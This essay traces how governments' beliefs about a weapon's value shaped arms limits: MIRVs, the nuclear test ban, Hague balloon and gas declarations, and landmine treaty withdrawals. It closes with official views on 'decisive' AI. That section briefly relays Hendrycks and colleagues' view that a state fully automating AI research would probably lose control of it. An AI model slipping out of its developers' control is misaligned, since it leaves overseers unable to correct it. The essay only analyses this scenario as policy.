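Soviet engineers began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973, and the first missiles carrying them entered service in 1974. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry heavier warheads. According to the Defense Department's official history, a couple of hundred accurate missiles could have destroyed the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

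Kissinger now wanted limits, and in May 1973 he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger admitted to the new secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, that the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him.

At Vladivostok in November 1974, the two governments provisionally agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. By then a ban was much harder to design. Potter (1977) noted that both countries had deployed MIRVs widely, and that most experts thought nobody could confirm their removal without inspecting the missiles at close range.

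In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

Kissinger had been warned. The arms control agency had calculated the threat to Minuteman in June 1969, and he described the problem to Nixon in a memorandum of July 1970. He seems to have misjudged the timing. He and Nixon expected the Soviet Union to take longer to catch up, and they gave less weight to what would happen when it did. More evidence of the danger would probably not have changed their decision, though a better estimate of Soviet progress might have.

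### What nuclear tests were for

A government that has finished its tests has much less to lose from a ban. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992. The Soviet Union carried out 715, and China carried out 45 before it stopped in 1996.

Most American tests helped develop new designs. Others measured the effects of nuclear explosions on military equipment, checked that a weapon would not explode in an accident, or investigated faults in weapons already in service. Designers at the weapons laboratories had long argued that they could not keep the stockpile reliable indefinitely without testing.

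Congress forced a halt to U.S. nuclear testing in 1992 with a law that allowed only a few more tests before a permanent end in 1996. President Bill Clinton chose not to conduct those tests and opened negotiations on a worldwide ban. By 1995 his officials were arguing about whether the treaty should allow small explosions. Some in the Defense Department wanted it to permit tests equivalent to several hundred tons of TNT, a few percent of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

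In the first stage, or primary, of a modern nuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a shell of plutonium until it begins to fission. A little deuterium and tritium then boosts the fission, as in the boosters that Oppenheimer's committee supported in 1949. The boosted primary sets off a much larger second stage. If boosting fails, the second stage may not ignite, so a test too small to reach boosting leaves out the step that designers most need to check.

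The Energy Department put the question to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government on defense. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *JASON Nuclear Testing Study*, examined each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. They concluded that the country could have high confidence in its existing weapons, and that tests below the level needed for boosting had limited value. Four of the 14 authors had spent long careers in the weapons laboratories.

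Whether to allow tests with yields of about 500 tons was harder to decide. Such tests would show whether boosting had begun, which could add confidence in a weapon that engineers had rebuilt or modified. But parts age and factories change their methods, so the United States would have to repeat the tests indefinitely, and the treaty would then ban only larger explosions. Drell and colleagues gave these tests a lower priority than close inspection of the weapons and simple steps to widen their performance margins, such as replacing the tritium more often. They found a permanent ban acceptable if the United States could withdraw when a serious and unexpected fault appeared.

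This answer concerned existing weapons. Officials who wanted a radically new design would have had far more use for tests. The Los Alamos Study Group, which monitors the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, criticized another JASON review in *Stockpile Stewardship*, warning that such panels are vulnerable when the government asks them narrow questions. The 1995 study is less open to that complaint because it considered tests of several sizes and found some benefit at one of those sizes. But nobody had asked JASON whether the United States should want new kinds of nuclear weapon.

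### Substitutes and safeguards

By then testing was becoming redundant for the United States, much as germ weapons had become redundant once it had nuclear weapons. Each year technicians take apart several weapons of each type and look for cracks, corrosion and other signs of age. Powerful X-ray machines photograph imploding mock primaries that contain another metal instead of plutonium. In tunnels in Nevada, scientists use explosives to compress real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. Supercomputers simulate the complete explosion, and scientists check the programs against measurements from past tests. The heads of the weapons laboratories report every year on whether any problem requires a new test.

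A country with few past tests cannot easily copy this system, because it has less data to check its programs against. The Arms Control Association's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* describes how confidence in untested weapons falls as their designs become more advanced. A newcomer could place little trust in an untested boosted bomb and very little in an untested hydrogen bomb. A country that already had nuclear weapons could still maintain and even improve them, since the treaty bans only explosions.

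A test ban preserves the ranking of countries at the time it begins. The naval treaty of 1922 did this openly, with a ratio that ministers had to negotiate. A test ban needs no ratio, because countries that have already tested keep their advantage even when the terms are the same for everyone.

Clinton announced on 11 August 1995, eight days after the date on the JASON study, that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He attached six conditions, known as safeguards. Under the first five, the government would fund a stockpile maintenance program, keep modern laboratories and their scientists, remain able to resume testing, improve its monitoring of other countries, and improve its intelligence on their nuclear programs. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared, after consulting Congress, to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and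 energy could no longer certify a type of weapon they considered critical.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, and Clinton was the first to sign. The treaty lets any member withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. By the measure that Downs and colleagues use, it required little of the United States, which had stopped testing four years earlier and had a substitute for testing that its advisers trusted. India, which wanted to keep the option of nuclear testing, refused to sign and tested in 1998.

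### The Senate and the National Academies

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Forty-eight senators voted for it and 51 voted against it, but approval required 67 votes in favor. Opponents argued that the substitutes for testing were unproven, that other countries could hide small explosions, and that a permanent ban was too long a commitment.

Senators on both sides could cite experts. The heads of the three weapons laboratories testified that the stockpile was then sound, but that the new tools would take years to complete and might not be adequate. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. Six former secretaries of defense opposed it, including Laird, who had briefly favored a MIRV ban thirty years earlier.

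The votes followed party lines far more closely than they followed any technical finding. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty, and no Democrat voted against it. But some of the opposition may have been less firm than the result suggests. Republican leaders had scheduled the debate on less than two weeks' notice after years of delay, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote.

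The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed the technical objections twice. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that the United States could keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the work. The reviewers also thought that no country could be confident of hiding an explosion of more than one or two thousand tons by setting it off inside a large underground cavity to muffle it. The second review, in 2012, found that both stockpile maintenance and monitoring had improved. The reviewers judged that Russia and China could not deploy strategic weapons well outside their past experience without several larger tests, which other countries would probably detect.

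Neither review led to another vote. By 2012 the substitutes for nuclear testing that senators had called unproven in 1999 had worked for well over a decade, but the Senate was no closer to approving the treaty. Senators, then, mostly used technical evidence to support positions they already held.

Evidence seems to have had more influence inside the executive branch. The JASON study helped settle the dispute over small tests, though Clinton had already committed to some form of ban. President George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not resume testing, and the laboratories had made no finding that would have required him to. Technical evidence most influenced the officials who had to decide whether a particular weapon needed a particular test.

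### "On an equal basis"

At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing on an equal basis with other countries. He said that Russia and China were testing in secret and that he did not want the United States to be the only country holding back, according to *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper MK. Within days, his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

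The dispute grew in February 2026, as the New START treaty expired. In Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of muffling its explosions to avoid detection. Later that month his colleague Christopher Yeaw said measurements from Kazakhstan pointed to a small underground explosion, and dismissed an earthquake or a mining accident as the cause. China denied the charge.

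Other specialists were less certain. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian report based on an AFP dispatch, said the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no convincing evidence of an explosion or of unusual activity at the Chinese test site. The head of the treaty's monitoring organization said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, although its network can miss very small explosions. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves, according to a New York Times report summarized in Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*. Terry Wallace, a former head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was surprised that DiNanno had stated the claim without qualification.

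The administration also did not make clear what it meant by testing. *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes Yeaw ruling out a return to "Ivy Mike style atmospheric testing", a reference to the thermonuclear test of November 1952. In March, DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what form a testing program might take. He did not rule out underground explosions, and he said that not testing put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage, according to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare. Ce spune oficialul Departamentului de Stat*.

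The Joint Chiefs had used the same word in 1949 about a Soviet hydrogen bomb. DiNanno's argument was also about what a rival might gain, so it did not depend on finding a fault in the American stockpile that a test would reveal. The JASON study found little value in very small explosions, which gives some reason to doubt that the disadvantage is large. But that finding applied to the United States, which had conducted over 1,000 tests, and a country with only 45 might learn more from a small one.

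Large nuclear tests would probably help America's rivals more than the United States. Experts interviewed for the Defense News article *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. On this view, the ban protects an American lead, and ending it for the sake of equality would give some of that lead away. The administration could reply that the lead is already shrinking if China tests while the United States does not, so the case for resuming depends heavily on the disputed evidence from 2020.

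The government has also tried to improve that evidence. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada. The NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve its detection of small nuclear explosions. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to have carried out. By early October the United States had not announced any nuclear explosion of its own.

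## Aerial bombing, gas and landmines: when beliefs about value changed

Thirteen years of evidence did little to change the Senate's view of the nuclear test ban, but governments have changed their minds about other weapons. If the utility explanation is right, limits should weaken as a weapon comes to look more useful and hold better as it comes to look less useful. Officials came to see aerial bombing as more useful between 1899 and 1914, and gas as less useful between the world wars. By the early 2000s, most European governments thought they could do without anti-personnel landmines, but five of them reversed their position after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

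### A ban for five years

In January 1899 Russia sent other governments a program for a peace conference at The Hague, which Scott (1915) reprints in *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907*. Russia proposed to ban dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons, and to keep armies and fleets from adopting any new firearms, or any explosives more powerful than those they already had.

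The wider freeze failed. Drawing on the official minutes, Hull (1908) reports in *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* that a British admiral objected that every country wanted the best arms it could get. A French compromise would have ruled out radical changes in naval guns for a fixed period. The delegations split seven to seven on it, with mostly small powers in favor and mostly large powers against. Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, doubted that his government would want to restrain invention.

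At first a subcommittee voted almost unanimously to make the balloon ban permanent. A Dutch general said that attacks from the air resembled treachery because troops could not guard against them, and a French general feared for civilians. A week later Captain William Crozier, an American officer who had voted for the permanent ban, asked his colleagues to limit it to five years.

Crozier pointed out that the balloon of 1899 could not be steered and carried very little. It dropped its explosives on whatever it drifted over, so armies would lose nothing by giving it up. But an inventor might produce an aircraft that could strike a critical point on the battlefield at a critical moment and "decide the victory". Crozier thought such a weapon would also be more humane, because it would shorten wars and confine the destruction to the places that mattered. He argued that governments could not make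 an informed decision to ban it forever before anyone had seen it. If aircraft were still crude when the five-year ban ended, governments could extend it.

France and Britain supported him. Russia asked for a ten-year ban, but the conference unanimously adopted a five-year ban. The ban, set out in Hague Declaration (IV,1) of 1899, applied only to wars between countries that had accepted it, and it stopped applying as soon as any other country joined the fighting.

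*Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, says that governments generally saw no significant military utility in the weapons they banned in 1899. Crozier's speech shows that at least one delegate thought such weapons might later be decisive, and everyone then accepted his motion. Because the ban lasted only five years, governments could give up a balloon they considered useless and remain free to use its successor once the ban expired.

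### The vote of 1907 and the air raids

The ban expired in July 1904. By the second conference, in 1907, engineers had built steerable airships. During the conference, delegates read that a German airship had reached thirty miles an hour. France's prime minister and war minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in the airship La Patrie, and had decided to organize a corps of airships to work with the forts on the German frontier.

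Belgium proposed renewing the ban for another five years, and Britain proposed extending it until the end of a third conference. The British version passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted in favor, while Germany, France, Russia and five smaller military powers voted against. Japan abstained, and its delegates explained that because the great military powers disagreed, Japan would have to keep developing air weapons against some countries whatever it promised the others.

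The votes are an imperfect measure of belief in the airship. France argued that a separate ban was unnecessary because the rules for land warfare already forbade armies to bombard undefended towns. Germany had supported renewal in the subcommittee on condition that everyone else did, and Hull thinks French opposition probably changed the German vote. Still, Russia, which had proposed the original ban, and France, which had supported it for five years, both now refused. Mainly the aircraft had changed in the meantime, although no airship had yet bombed anyone. Britain, which had more to fear than most countries from a weapon that could cross the sea, asked for the longest ban.

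Lawyers were arguing about the declaration within a few years. *Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey*, a law journal note on the war that began in 1911, considered whether the declaration prohibited Italian forces from dropping explosives from the air. The third conference, due in about 1915, never met.

In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Germany went on to make 51 airship raids and 27 airplane raids on Britain, which killed about 1,400 people. Scharre and Lamberth write that Germany did this despite the Hague bans. The rule against bombarding undefended towns is a better example of a broken promise than the balloon declaration, because Germany had voted against renewing the declaration in 1907.

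The raids did little military damage because the bombs rarely hit their targets. But they frightened Londoners and made a lasting impression on the British government. Between the wars every great power built up its air force. Germany concentrated on air support for its army, while Britain prepared to bomb enemy homelands. In the Second World War bombers destroyed whole cities and killed hundreds of thousands of civilians.

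### Gas in 1915

The conference of 1899 also banned shells whose purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Mahan cast the only vote against the ban in the subcommittee. He argued that nobody had yet made such a shell work, so delegates could not know whether it would be decisive or whether it would cause needless suffering. He also thought it illogical to object to gas while accepting torpedoes, which could drown hundreds of sailors at night. Andrew White, who led the American delegation, was unhappy with this position because gas might kill many civilians in towns. Every country at the conference signed except the United States and Britain, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

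Neither Mahan nor Crozier knew how valuable an untried weapon would be, but Crozier wanted a ban that would soon expire and Mahan wanted no ban. The countries that signed the gas declaration made a permanent promise about gas without knowing its military value, and they learned something about that value during the First World War.

Early results with gas were poor. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells containing an irritant at British troops, who were unaffected. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, where the cold turned the gas to liquid. These failures did not deter the German army. Governments had expected a short war, and by the spring they were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches.

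On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine into the wind. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and others fled, leaving a gap in the line. But the German infantry hesitated to advance into the gas, and the army failed to exploit the gap. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the 1899 Hague declaration banned gas only in projectiles.

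Germany also feared that France would use gas first. American newspapers had wrongly reported that France had a shell filled with poison gas, and Scharre and Lamberth think the reports may have encouraged Germany to hurry. The American Joint Chiefs reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb in 1949. In both cases, officials found a rival's program more alarming because they did not know what the weapon could do.

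Britain and France soon used gas themselves. At Loos, a few months after Ypres, the wind blew British chlorine back over British troops. By the end of the war, armies had fired 66 million gas shells containing 21 agents. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's 17 million dead. It injured many more than it killed, so the death toll understates its effects. But soldiers with protective equipment usually survived, and gas had little influence on the outcome of the war.

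### Gas in 1939–45

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons, though many countries reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. General Amos Fries, the head of the American Chemical Warfare Service, thought gas was as fair a weapon as the machine gun, but few people agreed.

When the Second World War began, all the major powers had chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but none made significant use of gas in battle. British planners intended to use gas if Germany invaded, but they thought explosive bombs would work better against troops on the beaches and planned to save the gas for captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. The United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan.

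According to Scharre and Lamberth, the main difference between the wars was that by 1939 governments knew gas would not transform a battle. Using it would bring retaliation in kind and make the war more horrible for both sides without giving either much advantage.

Low military value cannot be the whole explanation. Governments kept large stocks of gas and planned to use them in an emergency, so they must have expected some benefit. Germany had also developed nerve agents, which were much deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas. Its commanders had never used nerve agents in battle, but the same had been true of chlorine before Ypres, and this time they did not try the new weapon. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the disappointments of the previous war. Japan's use of small amounts of gas against China, which had none, also supports this explanation.

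Price and Tannenwald would object that this leaves out the taboo. The aversion to poison is old. In 1675, while at war, France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets, and the Union Army's code of 1863 prohibited only one specific weapon, poison. But this aversion did not prevent the attack at Ypres, so on its own it cannot explain why governments behaved differently a generation later.

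A better version of the objection is that the First World War strengthened the taboo. Officers learned that gas achieved little, and soldiers and the public learned to hate it. If so, gas became less useful and more shameful at the same time, and we cannot tell from the restraint of 1939–45 which change mattered more. Scharre and Lamberth think that views hardened further after 1945, because countries had avoided gas even in a total war and it therefore seemed like something civilized countries did not use. Nixon still kept American chemical weapons in 1969. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession, and by 2022 its members had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks under international verification.

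Governments probably limited gas but not bombers because of how officers expected each weapon to develop. Aircraft were becoming faster and carrying heavier loads, whereas armies had already learned to protect their soldiers from gas. Horror alone does not explain the difference, since bombers killed far more civilians. Performance in the First World War does not explain it either, since both weapons had disappointed the people who used them.

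### Landmines given up

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and it can stay dangerous for decades. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines and requires them to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarizes the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.

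President Clinton championed a ban early on, but the United States did not join because it wanted the mines to defend South Korea. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes how Washington nevertheless observed much of the treaty for years. It made no new mines, used them only in a single incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The government had refused a legal limit because it thought mines mattered in one place, and had largely done without them elsewhere. On 2 December 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth dropped the geographic restrictions on their use.

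Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, explain that supporters of a ban left a UN forum in which any government could block agreement. They set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote and brought in campaigners. By the paper's count, 111 countries have joined the resulting 2008 convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Starting without these countries made a ban possible, but those most committed to keeping the weapon gave up nothing.

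In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the cluster munitions convention. Its government said it needed the weapons to deter Russia.

### Landmines taken back

Ministers from Poland and the three Baltic states recommended that same month that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty as well, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. Withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) gives the dates of notice, and the demining charity MAG gives the dates of exit. Human Rights Watch and The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) report the plans for new mines.

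| | Notice given | Withdrawal took effect | Plans for new mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | none listed |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | one million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | almost 15 million, starting in 2026 |

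All five countries border Russia, belong to NATO and cited the growing military danger from Russia (Lehto, 2025, *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty*, Reuters). Their detailed claims were modest. Estonia's foreign minister said the armed forces would have more flexibility in choosing weapons (*Lithuania, Latvia & Estonia Officially Submit Withdrawal Notices From Ottawa Convention*, The Free Press Journal). Finland's government said mines would supplement its defenses (*Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, Ministry for Foreign Affairs).

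None of these governments called the mine a decisive weapon. They were willing to give up a useful but secondary weapon when an invasion seemed remote, and they wanted it back when one seemed possible. The Baltic states had joined the treaty between 2003 and 2005, and since then the threat of invasion had changed more than the mine had.

The treaty's rules may have encouraged them to leave early. A member that is at war when its six months' notice runs out remains bound until the war ends, so a government that thinks it may need mines has to withdraw while it is still at peace. Ukraine had not withdrawn before its war with Russia. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty during the war, but the treaty has no provision for this, and the other members rejected the move. Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including some that soldiers print in plastic and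 drop from drones.

Campaigners say that the military case is weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had argued before the 1997 ban that anti-personnel mines rarely affected the outcome of a war, and it was among the organizations that expressed deep concern about the withdrawals. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said that during Poland's withdrawal nobody had produced data showing that these mines had stopped Russian forces in Ukraine. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, which quotes him, adds that military experts credit whole belts of defenses with stopping them.

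Ploszka's complaint is fair, but missing data does not show that the mines are useless. Deep Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023, which gave nearby governments a recent example of mines working for a defender. Those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, and Russian artillery and drones covered the fields, so it is hard to say how much the banned mines contributed. Some delegations at the members' meeting in December 2025 argued that no military benefit could justify the harm to civilians. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians.

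Lebanon moved in the opposite direction, joining the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of a conflict, after years of citing its security situation as a reason to stay out. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that Lebanon says it has never produced or exported anti-personnel mines, and that mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 167 people there between 2015 and 2024. Not every government in danger wants mines, and Lebanon had mostly been a victim of them.

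The treaty still binds 162 countries. The 35 outside it include the United States, Russia, China and India, so most of the countries with the largest armies have never accepted the ban.

### How fast officials changed their minds

Officials needed less evidence to raise their opinion of a weapon than to lower it. France and Russia turned against the balloon ban within eight years, after peacetime flights but before anyone had used an airship in war. The five countries on Russia's border gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty a little over three years after the invasion of Ukraine, having watched the war without fighting in it. Officials lowered their opinion of gas only after the main armies had used it on an enormous scale for more than three years. A few failures had not changed their minds about a weapon. Germany tried chlorine after two disappointing attempts with other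 gases, and Britain invested in bombers after air raids that had achieved little.

Limiting a weapon that is still improving is difficult because early failures do not persuade officials that it will stay weak, while a single impressive demonstration may convince them that it will become powerful. In 1899 governments agreed unanimously to give up bombing from the air because they saw little military value in balloons. The ban lost the support of the main continental powers once they had aircraft they could steer.

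## What governments say and do about decisive AI

AI models are improving much faster than airships did before 1907, and for more than a decade writers outside government have claimed that the best models will eventually give their owner power over everyone else. It is less clear that officials believe this. Many call AI important, and many say their country must not fall behind, but a government can hold both opinions without expecting AI to settle a rivalry.

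### The history of the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build a machine far smarter than people could take control of the world before a second project caught up. He thought the answer depended mainly on how fast the machine improved. If it went from human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, the leading project would probably have no competitor, whereas if this took decades, several competitors would have time to emerge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his term for the possible result, a "singleton", meaning a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

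In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based advice to the American government on this idea. He thought AI could plausibly match people at most intellectual work by 2027, and that a lead of a few months could then be decisive. In passages that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, he argued that the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would locate them and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He wanted the United States and its allies to be clearly winning before they offered China a deal. China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

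*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the most detailed military version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers. In their scenario, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, the copies do a decade's work in a year. Each new model helps to design the next, so a developer with a small lead pulls further ahead.

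The leading state then uses its models to develop weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state might wreck a rival's power grid and communications with a cyberweapon, or overwhelm its army with drones, but the rival would still have its nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the state could also find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down any missiles the rival fired. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage as defined earlier, since a country with a working second-strike force can still refuse orders. Amadori and colleagues describe the last step, in which the winner makes its lead permanent by using force or threats to shut down every other AI program.

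A government could accept the early steps and doubt the later ones, expecting AI to speed up research, for example, but not expecting anyone to find every submarine. The claim also assumes that the winner can control what it has built. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think that a state that automated AI research at full speed would very probably lose control of it. They advise against a race for monopoly, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close.

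### What American officials say

The US government has published nothing about AI comparable to the secret 1969 staff studies of biological weapons. The most useful texts are an intelligence assessment and an order to the armed forces, both from early 2026.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, reports to Congress each year on threats to the country. In March 2026, ODNI (2026) called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and wrote that leadership in it gave the United States a "first-mover advantage". It listed military uses such as choosing targets, speeding up decisions, designing weapons and attacking computer networks, but did not predict that any of these would decide a war. It used stronger language about quantum computers, which may one day break current encryption, writing that their early developers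 would gain "an extraordinary technological advantage over others".

US intelligence analysts worried about falling behind in AI. They wrote that other powers' progress was challenging American economic competitiveness and national security advantages, and that China aimed to become the world leader in AI by 2030. Their assessment gave AI far more prominence than those of 2024 and 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Director of National Intelligence Gabbard presented the assessment to a House committee. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026), she repeated the point about China and said that humans had to stay in control of the machines.

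Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to senior Pentagon leaders on 9 January 2026 that AI would redefine "the character of military affairs" over the next decade. In the memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, he called this change a race in which "speed wins". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not explain whether "alignment" meant AI systems pursuing the right goals or offices working together.

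Hegseth called cycle times and adoption rates "decisive", referring to how quickly the armed forces learn, update their software and put models into service. He ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the forces within 30 days of public release. Of the seven projects meant to set the pace, one develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and another aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into new weapons within hours instead of years.

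Hegseth's belief was therefore mainly about adoption. He expected a force that uses AI well to beat one that uses it badly, and he assumed that American companies would keep supplying better models. He did not claim that the first country to build a superintelligent model would rule the rest. A training limit would still damage his plan, because the companies would soon have no better models to deliver.

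Other officials use "decisive" more loosely. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* describes data and AI as "decisive force multipliers". A force multiplier makes existing aircraft and crews more effective, so this is a much smaller claim than saying that data and AI will settle a war.

The American statements closest to Bostrom's idea are brief remarks. Trump said of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks (2026). John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said that comparing AI with "digital nuclear weapons" was not misplaced, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, a summary of reporting by the New York Times. Neither man explained in these remarks how winning would work, so it is hard to know how much of the argument either accepts.

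On 23 September 2026, hours before China's leader, Xi Jinping, arrived in the United States, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown. MeriTalk quotes him as saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Eleven days earlier, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that same day to pause advanced AI development, and had also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause.

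Stanley's phrase is an objection to stopping alone, the same objection the Joint Chiefs had raised to giving up the hydrogen bomb. It does not apply to Sanders's proposal for an agreement that would also bind China. But Stanley also said that the United States had to maintain its dominance in AI. That would be a reason to refuse a mutual limit too, as it was for Nixon with MIRVs.

### What is known of Chinese beliefs

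China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The latest five-year plan, quoted in War on the Rocks, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Both plans concern the economy at least as much as war. The government's 2019 defense white paper described "intelligent" warfare as approaching. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA, the American government's broadcaster, that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. This is close to Hegseth's view that speed wins.

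In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government also warned of strategic miscalculation, escalation and damage to the "global strategic balance". It presumably thought that AI could upset that balance. But a country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to call the race dangerous. Britain likewise had a self-interested reason to propose abolishing submarines, which threatened its shipping.

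The evidence is thinnest on whether Chinese leaders expect AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A five-year plan guides the work of officials and companies, and a position paper is meant to persuade foreign governments. Neither records what leaders say privately about the value of AI compared with missiles or ships. Those discussions are secret, as the Soviet ones about germ weapons were. English-language readers also get much of their information about Chinese military thinking from American officials and analysts, some of whom want a larger American effort and so have a reason to emphasize the Chinese one.

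Outsiders cannot be sure how far behind China is. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it has not released, so the gap could be smaller or larger than it appears from public comparisons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China's leaders have less reason than the Soviet negotiators of 1970 did to want a rival's program stopped, because they may expect to overtake it.

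### Chips and money

If American leaders believed that the country with the best models would gain a decisive advantage, they would try very hard to keep China from training them. They have done so only in part. American experts estimate that China is months behind in models but several years behind in making the advanced chips that run them, and the US government restricts sales of these chips. Yet it has licensed some sales to China of one Nvidia chip, the H200, and Hindustan Times reports that the administration has repeatedly changed its position on selling Nvidia's advanced chips there. McGuire called the policy "incoherent".

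Supporters of the sales can reply that Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to develop their own. That argument is sensible in a long commercial contest, but much less so if a lead of a few months could decide the contest permanently.

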